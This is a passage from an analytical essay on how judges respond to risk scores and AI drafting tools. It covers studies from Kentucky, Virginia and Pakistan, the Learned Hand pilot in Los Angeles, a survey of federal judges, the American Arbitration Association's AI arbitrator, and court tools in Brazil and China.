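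Neither the lawyers nor the model had the case files, so they could assess whether a ruling was clear and well reasoned, but not whether it left out a witness or misread a contract. Language models are especially good at making text clear, so using them is likely to improve the prose being graded even if it doesn't improve the decisions. The estimated fall in references to law is too uncertain to show whether rulings became less substantive.

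The trial's results do not support the warning in the paper's ethics appendix that access without targeted training may reduce the quality of rulings. The estimate for judges with generic training is an improvement of 40 points, with a standard error of 34, which is too imprecise to show whether quality rose or fell.

### The decisions themselves

Sultan Mehmood told the magazine that having experts evaluate large numbers of rulings was not feasible. Ash's more practical defence is that judges already use AI, so it is sensible to "put the judges in as strong a position as you can" with better tools and training. This is a good argument for preferring JudgeGPT to an ordinary chatbot, though the trial did not compare the two directly. It is weaker as a reason to encourage judges who do not use AI to start.

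Outside experts disagreed mainly because they were asking different questions. The economist David Autor called the productivity gain credible and expected it to grow as more judges used the tool, but use has since fallen. John Zeleznikow, who studies law and technology, accepted that courts could handle more cases faster but said it was unclear whether the quality of justice had improved.

The trial did not test whether judges treated similar cases more consistently. A language model scored the wording of the rulings for gender and religious bias, and the scores showed no reliable change, but two judges can both use unbiased language and still give similar defendants different sentences. To measure consistency, the researchers could have given the same few case files to batches 1 and 2 before batch 2 began training. A narrower spread of outcomes in batch 1 than in batch 2 would have shown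 greater consistency. The researchers could also have measured accuracy by comparing the judges' decisions with a panel's answers to the same files.

No one knows how often JudgeGPT supplied the outcome of a real case. The model that classified the conversations processed only the judges' prompts, not the replies, and nobody matched the replies to the eventual rulings. If judges asked how to decide a case in 8 per cent of the 135,021 conversations up to May 2026, they did so more than 10,000 times. Some may have wanted a second opinion on a view they already held. Comparing a sample of the replies with the final rulings would show how often the two agreed. Randomly withholding the assistant's suggested outcome in some of these conversations would show how often it changed the judge's mind.

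## What happened when courts adopted risk scores

Most courts that use risk scores never tested them in a controlled trial. They introduced the scores everywhere at once, often as part of a larger reform, so researchers had to find a comparison group afterwards. The most useful studies rely on a cut-off in the score, the date of a new law or the random assignment of cases to judges, and they cover many more judges than the Dane County trial did. They show that judges respond to scores and recommendations, but much less than reformers hoped. They provide little evidence that adopting the scores made the public safer.

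### A recommendation added to an existing score

In Kentucky, judges usually set bail over the phone. A pretrial officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides within minutes. From March 2011, officers used a fixed list of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. They could tell the judge whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the number. From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring.

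Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Before the law, 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail, which did not require them to post money. Afterwards, this share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants.

Albright also compared defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse (2 points each) scores 13, so the officer reports a moderate risk and a recommendation of lenient bail. An old felony conviction would add one point, and the officer would report a high risk and no recommendation.

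| Gap in lenient bail between defendants on either side of the line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 12.7-point gap overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the risk label also changes at that line and people just above it are more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap and attributed the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation. Of defendants with a score of 14, 16 per cent got lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of nearly 40 per cent.

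The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who had not used the label before. The line between low and moderate risk helps to estimate how often judges already used it, because the label changes there but the recommendation does not. The gap at that line before the law was 80 per cent of the gap afterwards (7.9/9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the label in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright estimates an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

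The true range is wider, because the figures from before the law cover less than three months and the 80 per cent is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. If judges had used the label in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero. But Albright also has evidence that depends less on this figure. Some people arrested for misdemeanours had no risk factors, so judges didn't need a label to see that they were low-risk. Their rate of lenient bail, which had been 66 per cent, also rose by about 15 points.

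### Blame and other explanations

If judges used advice only as information, the recommendation should have had no effect, because it followed automatically from a risk level that officers could already report. Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less harmful to judges, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases a defendant can now point to the recommendation if the release goes wrong. In McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright says that some of the blame may go to the legislature instead of the judge.

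The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Judges heard "moderate risk" without a percentage, so the recommendation may have suggested that this group was safer than they had thought. This can't easily explain the change for people with no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be safe. A more serious alternative is that judges deferred to the legislature's wishes, which were clear from the statute. Judges may also have wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason, which they now had to do when they set money bail against the recommendation. A couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

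Researchers could use the election calendar to test these explanations. If judges mainly fear blame, a lenient recommendation should have more effect on a judge about to face a contested election than on one who has just won. Respect for the statute or reluctance to give reasons should not depend on when the election is held.

The recommendation changed bail orders more than it changed who was in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, but would have risen by 37 points with full compliance. Albright's figure comes from a different comparison, and both could be right if most defendants who gained lenient bail would otherwise have paid money bail. McKay describes one defendant who could not pay, Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 and spent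 83 days in jail with bail set at $7,500.

Albright did not measure missed court dates or new arrests, so the study cannot show whether the extra lenient decisions were good ones.

### The same recommendation in different counties

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), also examined race, in a section the 2025 version leaves out. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk got lenient bail at similar rates. The law raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. After the law, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a 3.3-point gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

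Most of the difference came from which judges followed the recommendation, rather than from how each judge treated people of different races. Suppose one judge hears 95 white and five Black defendants, and another hears 60 white and 40 Black defendants. Both give lenient bail to 30 per cent of each group. If the first judge responds to the law by raising the rate to 50 per cent for both groups and the second changes nothing, about 42 per cent of white defendants and 32 per cent of Black defendants will get lenient bail, a gap of 10 points even though neither judge treats the races differently.

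When Albright accounted for differences between judges, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants responded less, perhaps because they expected the recommendation to give them less political cover. But these judges tended to work in less rural counties, and the link with race was also no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for that. A uniform recommendation can therefore make a state's courts less consistent if only some judges act on it.

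### Virginia's scores and reoffending

Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing nonviolent felony offenders in the early 2000s. If an offender's score was low enough, the state's sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, an alternative to jail or prison such as probation. In 2017, the American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, endorsed using such tools to identify low-risk offenders, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*.

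*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The working paper (2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion from incarceration, who were otherwise very similar. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

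To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible offenders with the change for offenders the tool did not cover. Judges had become more lenient towards low scorers and harsher towards high scorers, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates that the tool raised the share convicted of a new felony within three years by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 19.2 per cent. The standard error is about 0.5, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 1.8. This is much stronger evidence against a large benefit than the interim results from Dane County.

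The scores probably changed too few sentences to have a large effect on reoffending. Suppose that for every 100 people they sentenced, judges jailed three high-risk people instead of three low-risk ones, and the high-risk people were 10 percentage points more likely to reoffend. Even if jail prevented every new crime by the people held there, the change would reduce the number of reoffenders by only 0.3 per 100 people sentenced.

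The tool was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579, where guessing gives 0.5. A more sophisticated algorithm would have made little difference in this court system. Stevenson and Doleac built an alternative with a more flexible machine-learning method and more data about each person, but it reached only 0.591. They suggest that the low figures partly reflect how similar these offenders were to one another.

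### Mercy for young defendants

Judges sometimes departed from the scores for reasons that had little to do with predicting reoffending. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a shorter sentence. Young defendants got sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Adopting the tool still raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

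This makes it hard to count judges' errors. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may expect him to reoffend but think he does not deserve prison. If he reoffends, a researcher who defines accuracy by later crimes will count the decision as a mistake, although the judge may have predicted correctly.

Other departures are harder to defend. Black defendants got sentences about 12 per cent longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities in sentencing statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most.

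Average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced a separate risk tool for them, even though the guidelines used it only to allow longer sentences for people with high scores. People just above the tool's cut-off did get longer sentences than people just below it. But low scores may have protected judges from blame if they were lenient. The fall in average sentences supports Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results, because the Virginia tool never recommended leniency, so judges were not simply obeying it. However, Virginia sentenced relatively few sex offenders, and judges may instead have taken low scores as evidence that these people were less dangerous than they had thought.

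### A more favourable result from the same state

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports more encouraging results from a Virginia study led by Yi-Jen Ho, which covered more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. AI recommendations increased low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny, and shortened their jail terms by nearly a month on average.

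These results are consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's. Recommending people for diversion can shorten their sentences while the state's total use of jail stays the same, because people with higher scores get longer sentences.

The two studies do conflict over reoffending. Tulane University reports that when the tool recommended an alternative punishment, about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed and 25.7 per cent did if the judge chose incarceration. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending. But judges probably incarcerated people who looked more dangerous for reasons the score left out. If 25.7 per cent of those people would have reoffended whatever their sentence, the gap would be the same, but following the tool would not reduce reoffending.

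On this reading, the gap suggests that the judges knew something useful. Stevenson and Doleac have better evidence on this point because they used the cut-off to compare similar people who received different sentences. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, the opposite of what Ho's conclusion implies. The press release gives only raw reoffending percentages, so a more careful comparison in the study itself could still support Ho's conclusion.

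The studies agree more closely on race. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges were more likely to refuse it to Black defendants, who served about a month longer in jail on average than similar white defendants. Ho suggests encouraging judges to pause and reconsider when they depart from its advice.

### Which overrides improve decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well individual bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used their freedom to override recommendations, which neither Virginia study did. The judges receive a sheet with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, they may consider only these two risks, so leniency toward young defendants should not be a competing aim.

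To compare each judge fairly with the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues used the same release rate for both, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more arrests. For a judge who releases 70 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 70 per cent with the lowest scores.

The judge will have detained some of those low scorers, which raises the selective labels problem. The city's near-random assignment of cases to judges helps to solve it. Suppose some judges release 80 per cent of the low scorers, and 12 per cent of those released miss court or get arrested, while more lenient judges release 90 per cent, and 13 per cent do. Because the judges see similar defendants, the extra point must come from the additional people released. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100 per cent gives 14 per cent, the estimate for the algorithm.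 If 17 per cent of the people the first judge released missed court or were arrested, her choices were 3 points worse than the algorithm's.

In the real data, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, so they achieved complementarity.

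These results depend on the extrapolation. If the analysis doesn't use random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extrapolated in different ways, and when they looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests or defendants of different ages.

### What the better judges knew

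The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained an algorithm to imitate each group's decisions, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The better judges outperformed their imitation, which suggests they were adding useful information, while the worse judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

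In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records also show that the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. These judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, with no detectable improvement in the misconduct rate among those they released.

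A court could try to teach these habits, but the better group was only about six people, 10 per cent of the 62 judges in the study by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's count. Angelova and colleagues also found that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but a pattern among so few people is a poor basis for appointing judges.

The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often. If treatment made defendants more likely to return to court, some of these judges' success came from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions about whom to release. A court that copied their release decisions but not the treatment might not do as well.

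The study compares overrides with the algorithm's own choices, and every judge saw the scores, so it cannot show whether judges did better with the tool than they would have without it. The Dane County trial tested this and found no clear gain. Its tool also did less well against human decisions than the algorithm Angelova and colleagues studied, but they held the release rate fixed in their comparison and the trial did not.

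### The gains that simulations promised

Much of the early optimism about risk scores came from a simulation that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. They estimated that an algorithm deciding whom to release before trial could have reduced crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42 per cent without increasing crime. No court that adopted a tool has reported results close to these.

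The main reason is that the simulation replaced judges' decisions, while courts gave judges the scores only as advice. In Kentucky, the release rate rose by about a ninth as much as it would have if judges had always followed the recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that most jurisdictions generally cannot require judges to follow the recommendations. It concludes that the tools have had little effect on money bail and detention because judges frequently ignore them.

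Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the simulation may overstate the algorithm's potential gain. If bail judges are also reluctant to jail teenagers, some of the errors the algorithm appears to correct are deliberate leniency. Angelova and colleagues' results by age count against this explanation, at least in the city they studied. The crudeness of the tools in use does not seem to be the main problem there either, because the city's simple points scores predicted misconduct almost as well as an algorithm of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used.

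Making the recommendations binding would therefore probably reduce misconduct in that city. In simulations for Virginia, however, strict adherence reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. A binding rule would also stop the best judges from correcting the tool's mistakes. A court could let only judges with good records override the tool, but it would need many cases per judge to distinguish skill from luck.

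### Where officials almost never override

Override rates vary widely between institutions. The Virginia figures below come from David Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on US immigration detention.

| Who decided | What the tool advised | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia judges | Diversion from jail or prison | 57% |
| Virginia judges | No diversion | 27% |
| Dane County commissioners | Cash bail | 48% |
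| Dane County commissioners | Signature bond | 11% |
| US immigration officers | Detention | Almost none |
| Catalan officials using RisCanvi | A prisoner's risk level | Reportedly 3.2% |

The confirm-or-modify screen may well contribute to the Catalan figure by making people defer to the machine, but a comparison with the American court tools can't show this because RisCanvi differs from them in too many other ways. Its users work for a prison system, while judges are independent. They confirm a risk level rather than decide whether to release someone. Some would also have chosen the same level without the tool.

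Hausman suggests that immigration officers rarely override advice to detain because they lack independence. Albright, citing the same research, reports that releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall. Still, if staff rarely depart from a tool's advice, their employer can change policy by changing that advice, without openly issuing a new rule.

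Among judges, the override rate partly measures how far the recommendations differ from existing practice. Virginia's judges most often rejected lenient recommendations, while Dane County's commissioners most often rejected harsh ones. Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail for about 90 per cent of defendants, but judges had been giving it to only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. Judges would probably have overridden recommendations based on that cut-off much less often, but fewer decisions would have changed.

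### Judges who ignore the score

Some judges barely use the tools. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where courts had to start consulting a new sentencing risk tool in the first months of the pandemic. She found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. She attributes this largely to organisational factors and little to distrust of technology.

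Twenty-three interviews cannot show how often judges across the state ignored the tool, or whether it influenced them in ways they didn't notice. But they help explain why a low rate of agreement doesn't necessarily mean that judges considered the advice and rejected it. In Virginia, the recommendation was part of the sentencing guidelines, and in Kentucky an officer mentioned it on the phone. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that ordering courts to consult a score is not enough to make judges use it routinely. Stevenson and Doleac found that even in Virginia, judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

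Pretrial officers, like judges, sometimes depart from a tool's advice. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied why, and describes personal, professional and organisational pressures on them. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, officers recommended an override in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who then detains the defendant overrides the algorithm but follows the officer, and a simple count of overrides would record only the judge's departure.

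## AI drafting tools in courts and arbitration

Judges can ignore a risk score, as most did in Pennsylvania, without adding to their work, but if they ignore a draft ruling they have to write their own. Busy judges therefore have a reason to start from a draft even if they have little faith in the software that wrote it. Apart from the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, hardly anyone has measured how language model assistants affect decisions. Most other evidence comes from contracts, interviews, a survey and mistakes that became public.

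### From filings to a tentative ruling

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, which its maker calls an AI clerk. Six civil judges and their research attorneys can use it. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), the software combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the contract is worth about $314,000.

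Suppose an employer asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in an age discrimination case. The judge uploads the filings, which may run to hundreds of pages. The company says on Business Wire that the software then organises the record, researches the law and prepares an analysis suited to that type of motion. It can also draft a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that California judges often issue before a hearing. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that the software uses samples of the judge's writing to imitate her style. A feature called Deep Verify compares every sentence with the sources cited, which the judge can open through links. The court requires her to review and edit the draft before she adopts it.

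Like JudgeGPT's footnotes, Deep Verify is better at exposing an invented precedent than an omission, such as leaving out a witness who heard the manager complain about older staff.

The parties may never learn that AI wrote the first draft of a ruling. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI writes an entire document, and the pilot requires judges to edit every draft, so a judge who follows the pilot's rules never has to disclose the AI's role. Lawyers can still challenge a tentative ruling at the hearing, but knowing that AI drafted it would help them decide what to check.

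In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that Newsom wants judges who consult chatbots in this way to publish both their questions and the answers. This would let the losing side see whether the judge had asked a leading question.

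It isn't clear whether Learned Hand's drafts have affected any litigants in Los Angeles. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tests used motions that judges had already decided, and that the court was months or even years from adopting such a tool. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and David Slayton, the court's chief executive, said the six judges were using the software to help draft tentative rulings. A rule about editing drafts before adopting them would also have no purpose if all the drafts concerned finished cases.

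Slayton said the court would evaluate the tool every quarter but did not explain how. The spokesperson said only that the tool had to meet the standards expected of law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. As of May 2026, the company had not published the results of its own tests for accuracy and bias, and no independent evaluation appears to have come out since. Martin (2026) argues in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that the judiciary should run its own secure system for testing models, which would make courts less dependent on vendors' assurances.

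Old motions would be a good way to test whether drafts influence judges, because no litigant would be at risk. For each closely balanced motion, the software could write one draft that grants it and one that denies it. The court could then give each judge one of the two at random and ask for a ruling. If six judges each ruled on 20 unfamiliar motions, the grant rates for the two kinds of draft would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a smaller effect would require more judges or more motions.

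### Plans for criminal cases

The contract includes a plan to test the software in criminal, family and probate cases. In criminal cases, the plan covers motions to suppress, which ask a judge to exclude evidence, and requests from convicted people to reopen their cases. At a lunch for judges in March, two leaders of the court's criminal branch said the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge who attended said the software would draft tentative decisions on whether to reject a petition or let it go forward. Slayton and Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, denied any plans to do this, but the court confirmed that the contract permits it.

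A mistaken draft would be more dangerous here than in a civil lawsuit. Prisoners send these petitions directly to the court, and the process provides a lawyer only if the court finds merit in them. If a draft wrongly recommended rejection and the judge agreed, the prisoner might have no lawyer to notice the mistake. Michigan's Supreme Court already does some screening of this kind. Since the summer of 2025, it has used Learned Hand to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases.

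Neighbouring Riverside County has a more limited pilot under a $10,000 agreement. Seven civil and probate attorneys use the software mainly to draft research memos for judges, and the court does not use it for tentative rulings. Even so, when Klapper asked which tasks caused the most trouble, a court executive suggested that he concentrate on the criminal cases with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. A summary may save the most time in these cases, but a judge would also need the longest to discover what it left out.

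### Comparing the draft with a clerk's

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, accepts that AI could save judges time on repetitive work but objects to AI-written rulings. He argues that a proposed ruling "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. The court replied that clerks and research attorneys have long helped with research, analysis and drafting without taking over the judge's role. But Hochman had made the same complaint about clerks' drafts, and the long use of such drafts does not show that they have no influence on judges.

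The court could have made a better argument, that a judge who already starts from a clerk's draft loses nothing by starting from an equally good one written by software. Klapper adds that anyone can test software for bias, which is harder to do with a clerk. This is an advantage only if someone runs the tests and publishes the results.

Even if the software makes no more mistakes than clerks do, six judges who share it may all get the same wrong answer, while six clerks will make different mistakes. A judge also gradually learns which of her clerks is careless with dates, but what she learns about the software could stop being true if the underlying model changes.

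Many judges have no team of clerks. Without an AI summary, they may only skim the file, so even an imperfect summary could well be an improvement. A pilot of AI summaries should therefore record how much help each judge had before, because results from a well-staffed court may not apply to a poorly staffed one.

### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides a case first and only then has AI write the ruling. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Rodriguez does this in areas of law he knows particularly well. Samantha Jessner, who is testing Learned Hand in Los Angeles, and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, also told Wu that they decide before asking for a draft.

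A draft written to support a decision can't suggest a different one, so this practice largely answers Hochman's objection. But the AI may have influenced the decision earlier. Rodriguez usually starts preparing for a hearing by giving the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. If the timeline leaves out an important letter, he may form his view of the case without it. A judge who asks about one side's weaknesses should also ask about the other's.

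To keep his first view fully independent, Rodriguez would have to read the main filings before opening the timeline. That would use up some of the time the timeline saves, which he estimates at 30 minutes to an hour of a clerk's work.

Having AI draft the reasons also removes a useful check. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that she can't justify the result she had in mind. If a language model writes them, she may never find this out. She could recover part of the check by noting her grounds before the model drafts the reasons, then looking for any grounds it added.

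All this rests on what judges say about themselves, and they may sincerely but wrongly believe they decided before seeing the AI's analysis. Courts could check by using software that shows the analysis only after the judge has entered a provisional ruling, and that records the time of each provisional ruling.

### A survey of federal judges

The best figures on how many judges use AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Rodriguez helped to write. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges, and 112 (22.3 per cent) replied. More than 60 per cent of respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22 per cent did so daily or weekly.

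Few of them used AI to write rulings. The table gives some of the uses reported by the 110 judges who answered that question.

| Use of AI by the judge | Share | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting letters and other documents not filed in cases | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% | 3 |
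| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

Research and decisions are harder to separate than these categories suggest. A judge who follows the cases an assistant found may reasonably report only "legal research", although the choice of cases helped determine the result. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, saying they did not use AI in their work after reporting earlier in the survey that they used one of the tools. Three of them had reported using it weekly.

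Random selection makes this a much better survey than one that relies on volunteers, but the low response rate removes much of that advantage. The 60 per cent figure has a sampling margin of error of about nine points either way, and the 390 judges who did not reply add far more uncertainty. The share for the whole sample would be 14 per cent if none of them had ever used the tools and 91 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply, and judges who felt uneasy about their own use may have been less willing. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of problem. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about appeals courts.

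Judges also reported on their staff, and 39.8 per cent said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. The true figure may be higher, because some judges wrote that they did not know what their staff did. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI use. One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a version. The AI version cited 11 cases, 10 of which did not exist.

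### An arbitrator who starts from a draft award

In arbitration, where parties have a dispute decided privately instead of in court, one AI tool comes closer to deciding cases itself than Learned Hand does. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in late 2025 and later extended it to commercial ones. It takes only two-party cases that it can decide from documents, and both parties must agree to use it. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that the association considers the AI arbitrator unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex factual issues.

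The software does its work in stages, as the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains.

| What the software writes | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of each party's claims, exhibits and legal sources | The parties, who can correct them |
| A case summary, a timeline and a list of key issues | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| A summary of each key issue | The arbitrator |
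| An analysis of each key issue | The arbitrator |
| A proposed award | The arbitrator, who revises it as needed and issues it |

The system is formally advisory, because no award exists until a human arbitrator issues one. In practice, according to Feiner, the arbitrator clicks through a series of screens, confirming or editing the machine's work on each issue. An arbitrator who changes nothing ends up with a complete award and full reasons, ready to sign.

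Mistakes can also carry over from one stage to the next. Suppose a contractor argues that the owner agreed to extend a deadline. If the list of issues leaves this out, the software may not analyse it and the draft award may not address it. The parties' review is a good safeguard, because the contractor will probably notice the omission. But the parties never see the analysis or the draft award, so if the software lists the argument correctly and then analyses the contract incorrectly, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final. Litigants in Los Angeles, by contrast, can challenge a tentative ruling at the hearing but cannot correct the software's summary of their case.

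In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), the lawyer Omer Er says that the human's task shifts from deciding afresh to assessing the machine's reasoning. He also warns that software trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards may disadvantage arguments not considered in those awards. An arbitrator who reads the software's draft first may struggle to correct this, because the draft will present the dispute in the familiar way.

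The association does not appear to have published how many cases the system has handled or how often arbitrators change its drafts. The law firm Travers Smith has pointed out that parties would want to know whether arbitrators confirm or overturn the AI's decisions. A partial answer is the association's claim, reported by Feiner, that arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human arbitrator.

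The meaning of this claim depends on how the association measured disagreement. Suppose two arbitrators who decide the same disputes separately reach different results in 20 cases out of 100. If an arbitrator and the AI also decide separately and differ in 20, the AI is about as close to the arbitrator as a colleague would be. But an arbitrator who reads the AI's draft first will probably be drawn towards it. If she still rejects its result in 20 cases, she would probably have disagreed with it more often had she decided first, which would mean the AI agrees with her less often than a colleague does.

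The association told Feiner that such disputes usually took 60 to 75 days and that it expected the AI arbitrator to cut this to between 30 and 45, a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent. In its early results, cases finished 20 to 25 per cent faster, about half the expected improvement, and parties saved at least 35 per cent of the cost. The smaller gain in speed could be a good sign if arbitrators are spending the extra time on review, but the published figures don't show how the time is spent.

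Dechert suggests that parties can also do a trial run of their documents with the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI reasoning to produce non-binding decisions. A well-funded party could try ten versions of its argument and file the one that did best. This could matter because stronger advocates often won before the AI judges that Suttle and Lillis tested.

### High-volume drafting in Brazil

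Brazilian courts have a stronger reason than most to want AI drafting tools. They had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, which Ferrari and colleagues put at 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 56 minutes for each ruling, even if the judge holds no hearings and decides no preliminary motions. National rules now require a human to review AI-generated text before it becomes part of a ruling, but they don't give judges more time for that review.

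Brazil's courts have built several drafting tools. ASSIS, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings at a judge's request. Logos does similar work for the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional cases. MARIA, at the Supreme Court, writes summaries and headnotes for opinions, which the justices then edit. A headnote doesn't change the decision, but people who read only the headnote will rely on the software's account of what the court decided.

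The most detailed figures concern Athos, an older tool that groups appeals raising the same legal question so that the Superior Court of Justice can settle them with one precedent. By mid-2021, parties had ended more than 350,000 cases in the lower courts without taking them to the Superior Court. Appeals by the federal government's lawyers were down 11.2 per cent from a year earlier. Ferrari and colleagues say Athos contributed to these results, and a clear precedent could plausibly discourage hopeless appeals. But the comparison covers the pandemic, which disrupted courts everywhere, and has no control group. It also measures the number of appeals, not whether the court grouped the right cases together. A litigant whose case differs in some important way could lose because the software grouped it with thousands of others.

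Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped write the national rules, so the paper's description of the tools is well informed but not independent. The paper does not report how often judges change the drafts.

### Alerts and performance reviews in China

In China, the tools also help senior officials supervise judges. Since 2015, courts have been building similar-case software, which Ferrari and colleagues call the Same Type Case Reference system. It can find similar cases, draft judgments and calculate an expected sentence. It is partly meant to limit the discretion of ordinary judges.

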